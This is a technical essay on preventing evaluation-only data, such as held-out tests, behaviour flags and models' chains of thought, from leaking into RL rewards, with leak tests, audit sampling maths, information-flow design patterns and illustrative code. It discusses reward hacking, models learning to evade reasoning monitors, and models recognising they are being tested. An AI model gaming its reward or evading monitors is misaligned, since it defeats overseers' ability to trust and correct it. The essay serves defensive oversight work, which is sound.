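Repeated scoring also reduces noise. Suppose a grader's repeated scores for the same program, on a scale from 0 to 1, have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the leaked field lowers them by 0.01. With one reading of each version, v is 0.02 and the test needs 1,568 rollouts. With five readings, v is 0.004 and it needs 314. Both take about 3,140 grader calls, so repetition reduces the number of rollouts but not the grading cost. If the field also affects some programs more than others, it is better to spend those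 calls on new rollouts, because rereading the same program doesn't average out that variation.

Pairing and averaging work well together. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, considers two models tested on the 164 problems of HumanEval. Without either method, the difference between their scores must be at least 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. Either method alone reduces this threshold to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

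These calculations assume independent rollouts, but several attempts at the same task are not independent. In one reading-comprehension test, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error, which would multiply the required sample by nine. Sampling one attempt per task avoids this problem.

A test that finds no leak can still miss a small one. With 3,920 pairs, 5 per cent of which disagree, the test has only about a 29 per cent chance of detecting a shift of half a percentage point, and training may repeat that shift over millions of rollouts. The team should report the range of effect sizes consistent with its data, as well as whether it detected an effect.

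### How many reward inputs to read

After Anthropic disclosed that reward code had received its models' chains of thought, Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* proposed two checks. The first is to read 100 random samples of the exact input to the reward function or reward model. If a fraction p of episodes is faulty, the chance that n random samples include at least one faulty episode is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

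| Share of episodes with the fault | Chance of catching it in 100 samples | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

The first row matches the larger of Anthropic's two errors. Someone reading 100 samples would almost certainly have caught it, since even a reader who overlooks half of the faulty inputs would catch the fault 98 per cent of the time. But the reader has to know what to look for, and Redwood Research suggests that poor communication about this may have been part of the problem at Anthropic.

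The last row matches Anthropic's smaller error, which affected fewer than 0.01 per cent of episodes. Reading 30,000 inputs by hand is impractical, but a program could search them all for the markers that surround reasoning text. Because many of these episodes came late in training, Redwood Research also suggests that audits could focus on the parts of training that most influence the model.

Reading the grader's inputs shows whether it receives protected information, but not whether that information affects the reward. Redwood Research's second proposal tests for an effect by altering the reasoning in random rollouts, keeping the rest of each rollout fixed, and checking whether the reward changes. This is the perturbation test with the reasoning as the protected field. Redwood expects that software could detect reward differences larger than the grader's ordinary variation. The choice of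 alteration matters because a grader that gives the same reward after a paraphrase might still give a different one when the reasoning states a plan to cheat.

Redwood Research estimates that noticing the larger error should have taken a few person-hours, and that setting up a process to catch most faulty environments before training would take a couple of person-weeks. These are an outsider's guesses, and the post describes its account of what happened inside Anthropic as wild speculation. The post also notes that a company may not have a representative set of environments to sample from until it has trained its first production model.

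### Sampling by environment

A fault in reward code usually affects every episode of the environment that uses the code. Anthropic traced its 8 per cent to three kinds of environment. Checking a few episodes from each environment therefore finds rare faults with far less reading than checking a random sample, which mostly contains episodes from the most common environments.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes regular audits during RL training in 147 environments. Every one to three days, the team ran automatic checks on 10,000 to 100,000 sessions, looking for signs such as attempts to read the grader's files or many sessions with exactly the same score. The team also took the three best sessions from each environment, reconstructed the work that the grader had scored, and checked what it actually did.

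Sampling three episodes from each of 147 environments, 441 in total, covers every environment. A random sample of 441 episodes from the whole run has only a 4 per cent chance of including an environment that has faulty reward code and supplies 0.01 per cent of all episodes. If the fault affects only a fifth of that environment's episodes, 14 random episodes from each environment, or 2,058 in total, give a 95 per cent chance of catching it. Random sampling across the whole run would need about 150,000 episodes for the same chance.

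Reading the highest-scoring sessions can reveal hacks and leaks that raise the reward, but a leaked penalty lowers the scores of the sessions it affects. Reading a few randomly chosen sessions from each environment would help catch those leaks too.

The advantage disappears when a fault isn't confined to particular environments. For example, a rule that fails to remove reasoning when the policy runs out of tokens may affect a few long rollouts in every environment. The team would then do better to group rollouts by length or by how they ended, and sample from each group.

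## Designs that keep evaluation-only fields out of the reward

Good design prevents many leaks that tests would otherwise catch only after the code was written. It does this mostly by never giving the reward code an evaluation-only value. Computer-security researchers worked out the principles decades ago for machines that store both secret and public files.

### Choosing what to protect

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced noninterference for computers shared by people with and without a security clearance. Noninterference requires that users without a clearance see the same outputs whatever the cleared users do. SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, says it gave military security policies a formal basis.

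For the median task, the secret inputs are the held-out pass rate, the behaviour flag and the difficulty estimate. The team also has to decide which output to protect from them. If it protects only the reward, it may still use a filter that drops flagged attempts, because the filter changes no reward. If it protects the policy's parameters, two runs with the same random seeds but different recorded flags must end with identical parameters, which rules out the filter. If it protects the released model, it also can't pick the checkpoint with the best held-out score. Code can enforce the first two protections, but enforcing the third depends mostly on people.

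A weaker guarantee lets protected information influence training but limits how. In the method described in *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026), privileged information changes only the size of each token's update. Whether training reinforces or discourages the token depends on whether the answer was correct. The paper concludes that the privileged information cannot affect the direction of the parameter updates. That is true for each token, but privileged information can still change the direction of a whole update, which adds the contributions of many tokens. For example, if one token pushes the parameters north and another pushes them east with equal force, they move north-east. If the first push doubles and the second halves, they move only 14 degrees east of north.

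### Labels that follow the data

Noninterference defines the goal, and *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gives rules a programmer can use to reach it. Every file or variable belongs to a security class, and a flow relation specifies which classes may pass information to which. The median task needs only two classes, training and evaluation. Training information may flow into evaluation objects, as when the evaluator reads a program, but evaluation information may not flow into training objects, which include the reward.

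When code combines values, the result belongs to the lowest class that all of them may flow into, which Denning calls the join. The script that averaged the hidden and held-out pass rates into a field called "quality" combined a training value with an evaluation value, so "quality" belongs to the evaluation class, whatever its name. This rule solves the relabelling problem, provided the software tracks every value's class.

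Denning also distinguishes explicit flows, where a statement copies a value or calculates with it, from implicit flows, where the value only determines whether a statement runs.

```python
# Illustrative
reward = hidden_rate
if behaviour_flag == 1:
    reward = 0.0
```

When the flag is 0, Python skips the last line and the reward stays at 0.9. The flag can still be inferred from the reward, because a flag of 1 would have made the reward 0. A tool that followed only assignments would miss this leak, so the class of a condition has to count towards the class of everything assigned under it.

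Software can apply these rules before a program runs. *Certification of programs for secure information flow* (1977) presents a check, simple enough for most compilers of the time, that can prove a program's public results do not depend on its secret inputs. Reward code is harder to check this way because it is usually Python, and it may construct the names of the fields it reads as it runs. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), which restricts agents rather than rewards, uses a library that applies the rules while the program runs. Each computation has a current label, and reading data raises it. Under such a system, a reward function that had read the behaviour flag could no longer write to the reward, even if it never used the flag.

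Labels tend to spread, however. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels become useless. This could happen quickly in RL. If a team uses a held-out score to choose a checkpoint and continues training from it, every later rollout strictly speaking depends on evaluation information. Practical systems therefore allow declassification, a controlled exception that releases specified information. The team could record its decision to continue from that checkpoint as an exception, while keeping the scores behind the decision protected.

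### Tags for legitimate use

Statisticians have had a similar problem with predictive models. *Leakage in Data Mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich, 2011) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target that should not legitimately be available to the model. For example, a model that predicts which patients have an infection may look excellent if its data include antibiotics prescribed after the diagnosis.

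To prevent leakage, the team first attaches legitimacy tags while collecting the data, which record what each item may be used to predict. It then builds its training examples from legitimate data alone before any modelling starts, a step called learn-predict separation.

For the median task, each tag would state what a field may be used for, not how secret it is. The difficulty estimate may appear in reports but not in the reward. The reward may use the hidden tests, but the policy's prompt may not include them. If the software uses these tags to select the inputs before passing them to the reward function, the function has no access to forbidden fields. The team should write the tags when it collects the data, because a year later nobody may remember which tests produced a number called "quality".

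### An allow-list for the reward's inputs

The simplest way to apply all this is to pass the reward function an object with room for the scoring fields and nothing else.

```python
# Illustrative
@dataclass(frozen=True)
class RewardInput:
    program: str
    hidden_tests: tuple[str, ...]

def reward_input(record):
    return RewardInput(
        program=record["program"],
        hidden_tests=tuple(record["hidden_tests"]),
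    )

def reward(x: RewardInput) -> float:
    return run_tests(x.program, x.hidden_tests)
```

Adding a `difficulty` column to the dataset doesn't change the reward, because `reward_input` doesn't copy the column. A stray `score` entry is harmless for the same reason.

A deny-list, which removes the known evaluation-only fields and passes on the rest, looks like less work.

```python
# Illustrative
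DENIED = {"held_out_pass_rate", "behaviour_flag", "difficulty"}
visible = {k: v for k, v in record.items() if k not in DENIED}
```

A deny-list stops working when someone adds an evaluation-only field without updating the list. If a colleague adds `held_out_pass_rate_v2`, or stores the monitoring program's comments under `notes`, the new field goes straight to the reward function. If a team adds 30 such fields over a project, with an independent one-in-twenty chance of forgetting to deny each, the chance that at least one gets through is 79 per cent. An outdated deny-list lets the field through without an error, whereas an outdated allow-list withholds something the reward function needs, which usually stops it with an error that somebody will fix.

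The main drawback of an allow-list is that every kind of task needs its own input type, which is tedious in a run that mixes mathematics, programming and office work. Libraries such as TRL and verl also pass the full metadata to the reward function, so the team has to apply `reward_input` in a thin wrapper function before any scoring code runs. An allow-list checks the names of fields, not where their contents came from, so held-out tests will pass through if a script puts them in `hidden_tests`. It also doesn't stop the reward function from opening files or reading global variables.

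### Data that code cannot overwrite

`RewardInput` is frozen, which means that assigning to one of its fields raises an error. Prime Intellect made `TaskData` immutable in verifiers v1 in the same spirit. Freezing blocks overwriting but not reading, and it misses some overwriting too:

```python
# Illustrative
task.hidden_tests = task.held_out_tests      # raises an error
task.info["hidden_tests"] = held_out_tests   # works if info is an ordinary dictionary
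```

The second line succeeds because freezing an object doesn't freeze a dictionary inside it.

Freezing the task data also does not protect results that functions store in a shared state object, as when two metrics stored their pass rates under the same name. Those functions should return their results instead. This requires some extra code, or repeated work where one function used to reuse another's result.

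Prime Intellect advises users to keep each configuration setting on the narrowest object that needs it. Applying this advice to data would move the held-out tests out of the task object. The library also records a hash, a short fingerprint of a task's exact data, on every trace. If the median task has different hashes in two runs, its data changed. Comparing hashes would therefore have drawn attention to the new difficulty column that changed the reward in an earlier example.

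### A separate store for measurements

A team can also keep evaluation-only data where the trainer has no permission to read it. The team writes each measurement to a separate store under the rollout's identifier.

```python
# Illustrative
# Training process: cannot read evaluation_store
rollouts.write(rollout_id, program)

# Evaluation process: cannot write to rollouts
program = rollouts.read(rollout_id)
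tests = evaluation_store.read("held_out_tests")
evaluation_store.write(rollout_id, run_tests(program, tests))
```

Denning describes systems that work this way. A process may read only from classes whose data may flow into its own class, and may write only to classes that its own class's data may flow into. The trainer therefore cannot read the evaluation store, and the evaluator cannot write anything that the trainer reads. The second restriction is easy to forget, but without it an evaluator with write access to the rollouts could put the pass rate back into the record under a harmless name. Together, the two restrictions block both explicit and implicit flows, even if the reward code is badly written.

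This is the strongest of the patterns, but it probably takes the most work because the team has to maintain two stores and two sets of credentials, and join the records whenever somebody investigates a run. The identifiers should be random, since one like `median-0031-flagged` would reveal the flag.

Permissions do not control side effects. Denning's model leaves out covert channels, such as one process's effect on the load of the system. Suppose the hidden and held-out tests run on the same machine, and a program makes the held-out tests very slow. The hidden tests may then hit their time limit, so the evaluation lowers the reward even though the trainer never read a held-out result. Running the evaluation on a separate machine prevents this.

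### Fixing the reward before the evaluation

The software can record the final reward before it evaluates the rollout. The reward then cannot depend on the evaluation's measurements, because they don't exist yet.

```python
# Illustrative
r = reward(reward_input(record))
reward_log.append(rollout_id, r)    # nobody can edit this entry later
evaluation_queue.add(rollout_id)
```

The trainer then takes its rewards from the log. This removes the race between reward functions and metrics that run in parallel. It takes little computation, but evaluation results arrive later, so the policy may already have trained on a rollout by the time an alarm fires.

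The order does not protect data that existed before the rollout, such as the difficulty estimate or the held-out tests themselves. It also does not keep measurements out of later rewards. If the evaluator writes each task's latest held-out pass rate into its dataset row, rewards for the next attempts at that task can depend on it. A filter that runs after the evaluation could also drop attempts while every logged reward stays correct, so the team should log which attempts entered each update, along with their advantages.

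### Separate types for metrics and rewards

A metric and a reward are both numbers, so a changed weight or a careless sum can make a metric part of the reward. Giving them different types in the code makes this harder.

```python
# Illustrative
@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Metric:
    value: float

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Reward:
    value: float

def total(terms):
    for weight, term in terms:
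        if not isinstance(term, Reward):
            raise TypeError("only rewards count towards the total")
    return sum(weight * term.value for weight, term in terms)
```

Giving a metric a weight now raises an error. The line that added up every number in a dictionary would return zero, because the dictionary would contain no plain numbers, and somebody would soon notice the zero.

A programmer can still write `Reward(metric.value)`, but hardly by accident. The team can forbid that line and provide one function for promoting a metric, with a rule that a second person must approve every use:

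```python
# Illustrative
promote("held_out_pass_rate", approved_by=reviewer, replacement="held_out_set_2")
```

This is a form of declassification. The `replacement` argument is there because a team that trains on a measure needs a new one for evaluation, and the best time to ask for it is before the change. Reviews slow down experiments, though, and people who change their rewards every day may start approving promotions without reading them.

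Verifiers v1 separates data, metrics and rewards, but a configuration file can still bring evaluation-only information into the reward by changing a zero weight or adding a reward function. Prime Intellect allows that function to come from any import path, including a local file. A team can guard against both changes by comparing the final configuration, after all overrides, with an approved list when the run starts.

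```python
# Illustrative
if active_rewards(final_config) != APPROVED:    # names, weights and code versions
    raise RuntimeError("unapproved change to the reward")
```

The list needs code versions because the contents of a file can change while its path stays the same.

### Grader prompts built from named fields

For a model grader, the equivalent of an allow-list is a prompt builder that takes each field by name.

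```python
# Illustrative
def build_prompt(task: str, program: str) -> str:
    return TEMPLATE.format(task=task, program=program)
```

This builder sends only two pieces of text, whatever else the record holds, while the earlier one converted the whole record. The drawback, as with typed inputs, is that each kind of task needs its own builder.

A field may also contain more than its name suggests, especially when the software stores a model's reasoning and answer in one string. It is safer to separate the two as soon as the policy produces them, and to treat a rollout with unfinished reasoning as having no answer, than to search the string later for the markers that divide them.

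OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out early guidelines for the safety documentation that OpenAI thinks developers should need before continuing any frontier RL run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines call for hiding a model's reasoning from automated graders, so that models do not learn to evade monitors that read it, and for tuning graders to penalise models that try to exploit the test environment. The guidelines thus deliberately make detected hacks part of the reward, but keep the model's reasoning out of it so that monitors can use that reasoning as evidence.

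OpenAI expects the guidelines to change, and a rule about graders doesn't cover ordinary code that searches a model's text for the right answer. But the company has since tied training to formal reviews. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company has already introduced safety cases, and it requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. Redwood Research thinks company staff and outside activists would be mistaken to focus too much on keeping reasoning away from graders, because that might not be enough to keep the reasoning informative.

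### Evaluation labels inside a reward model

These patterns control what a reward function reads when it runs. A reward model can also contain information from evaluation data if its developers trained it on that data.

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, present a judge for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A language model rates each attempt on seven dimensions, such as how much of the task the agent completed, and a small statistical model turns the ratings into a score. The team identified three points where evaluation data could leak into the judge and used a control at each:

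- The judge's training examples share no task goal with the benchmarks or the RL environments.
- The team tuned the judge's prompts on separate examples, about 20 with human ratings and about 1,000 with descriptions by another model, and never on benchmark answers.
- The statistical model reads only the ratings, with nothing that identifies the task.

The last control works like an allow-list. The version for RL takes only five ratings as input, so it has little capacity to memorise the solution to a particular task. But Wan and colleagues fitted it to about 1,000 attempts by the untrained policy, labelled by the same rule-based evaluation that later measured the trained policy's success. Under Denning's join rule, every reward from the judge therefore belongs to the evaluation class. Little evaluation information reaches the reward this way, because the team froze the statistical model before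 training began, and this case shows why strict labels need exceptions.

The team also measured how much this fit mattered on tasks in presentation software by replacing the RL version with one fitted to three reward benchmarks and none of the policy's attempts.

| Reward for training | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|
| Rule-based evaluation | 30.4% |
| SeekJudge, fitted to benchmarks | 36.5% |
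| SeekJudge, fitted to the policy's attempts | 38.8% |

Scores from repeated runs have a standard deviation of about 2.0 points, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8. The 2.3-point gap between the two versions of SeekJudge could easily be chance. The 6.1-point gap between the benchmark version and the rule-based reward is less likely to be, though it comes from one policy and one application. The benchmark version also relies partly on rule-based labels, because one of its three benchmarks uses them.

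Apart from that one fit, SeekJudge's reward did not use the rule-based evaluation, which made the evaluation useful for detecting reward hacking. When Wan and colleagues trained a policy with another judge, CUAJudge, the share of attempts that the judge accepted rose by 30.1 points, but the share that passed the rule-based evaluation rose by only 5.1. With SeekJudge, the shares rose by 13.7 and 9.5 points. Some of SeekJudge's closer agreement with the rules may come from the fit to their labels.

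### After a leak

A team that discovers a leak first has to find the affected rollouts, in earlier runs as well as the current one. Complete records make this much easier. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends write-once storage for agents' transcripts, which would prevent anyone from altering them before an investigation. The team can then recompute each reward without the leaked field. Prime Intellect documents a way to re-score saved runs in verifiers.

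The count should include affected groups as well as single rollouts, because GRPO scores each rollout relative to the others in its group. One wrong reward in a group of eight usually changes all eight advantages. If a leak affects 1 per cent of rollouts at random, it affects 7.7 per cent of groups of eight.

Whether to retrain depends partly on how much of the training signal came from the leak. Redwood Research makes a rough estimate by dividing the standard deviation of the leak's effect on the reward by the standard deviation of the reward, then multiplying by the number of rollouts. If those standard deviations are 0.02 and 0.4, then after 51,200 rollouts the policy has had the equivalent of 2,560 rollouts in which only the leaked field affected the reward. Redwood bases this rule on simple policy-gradient methods with small learning rates. Under GRPO, the estimate can be far too low,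 because a tiny leak determines the entire update in any group whose intended rewards are equal. Applying the same calculation to the advantages avoids most of the problem.

The purpose of the measure also matters. Redwood worried about the hypothetical case in which training removed rare mentions of bad goals from the model's reasoning. That reasoning would probably still have revealed damaging actions, so a team reading it to catch such actions could perhaps have continued, while a team reading it to learn the model's goals would have lost its evidence.

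Correcting the reward and continuing training takes the least work, but it may not undo what the policy has learned. If the policy learned a hack that the intended reward also fails to detect, the corrected reward will keep reinforcing it. Going back to the last checkpoint before the leak removes the hack but discards all training since then. Retraining from that checkpoint also gives the best evidence of what the leak did, because the team can compare the retrained policy with the original one.

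In either case, the team should stop using the leaked measure as independent evidence about the affected policy or any model that learned from its outputs. Results from before the first affected update are still valid, so the chart should mark that update. The same tests can still measure a policy that the leak did not affect.

The replacement has to come from a different source. Setting aside ten of the twenty held-out tests would achieve nothing, since the policy has already trained on all twenty. For the median task, someone who has never read the old tests could write a trusted solution and compare it with the policy's programs on thousands of random lists. The team should then run the old and new tests on both the last clean checkpoint and the current policy. The results might look like this:

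| | Last clean checkpoint | Current policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old held-out tests | 0.60 | 0.85 | +0.25 |
| New held-out tests | 0.58 | 0.66 | +0.08 |

About two thirds of the apparent gain does not show up on the new tests. Comparing changes in scores rather than the scores themselves mostly corrects for any difference in difficulty between the two sets of tests.

Finally, the team should tell everyone who relied on the measure which field leaked into the reward and how, which models and what share of rollouts were affected, and what the team could not establish. It should also correct any published scores. Outside reviewers can improve this notice. Redwood Research struggled to assess key claims in OpenAI's draft about its own exposure, and OpenAI then added answers to Redwood's most important questions. The final post still left out the scale of the RL training, which is commercially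 sensitive. Redwood considered this the most important omission.

### Routes that remain open

The table shows whether each of the six patterns stops leaks through the main routes into the reward or the update, assuming that the separate store holds all the evaluation-only data. "Partly" means that a pattern stops some versions of the leak.

| Route | Typed input | Immutable data | Separate store | Reward fixed first | Separate types | Named prompt fields |
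|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward code uses a forwarded dataset column | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| A metric overwrites data that the reward uses | partly | partly | yes | yes | no | no |
| A sum or a shared name mixes a metric into the reward | partly | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Someone gives a metric a weight | no | no | yes | partly | yes | no |
| A grader reads the whole record | partly | no | yes | partly | no | yes |
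| A filter drops attempts by their held-out results | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Developers fit a reward model to evaluation labels | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| People choose checkpoints by held-out score | no | no | no | no | no | no |

In the last two routes, someone with permission to read the measurements may look at a chart of held-out results and then rewrite the reward function or pick the next batch of tasks by hand. No type or access rule can prevent this without hiding the results from the people who need them. A team can record each decision that used a held-out score and ask the evaluator for a pass or fail instead of an exact number.

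Safety thresholds create the same problem. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines advise developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds that block a model from going further. This is sensible, but it also selects models by their score. Suppose a model that ought to fail has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the team keeps adjusting the training and retesting until a model passes, the chance of a lucky pass within ten attempts is about 40 per cent. A second test set, unopened until a model passes the first, would catch most of these cases if its errors were independent, but the team would need a new one each time it returned to training because of a result.
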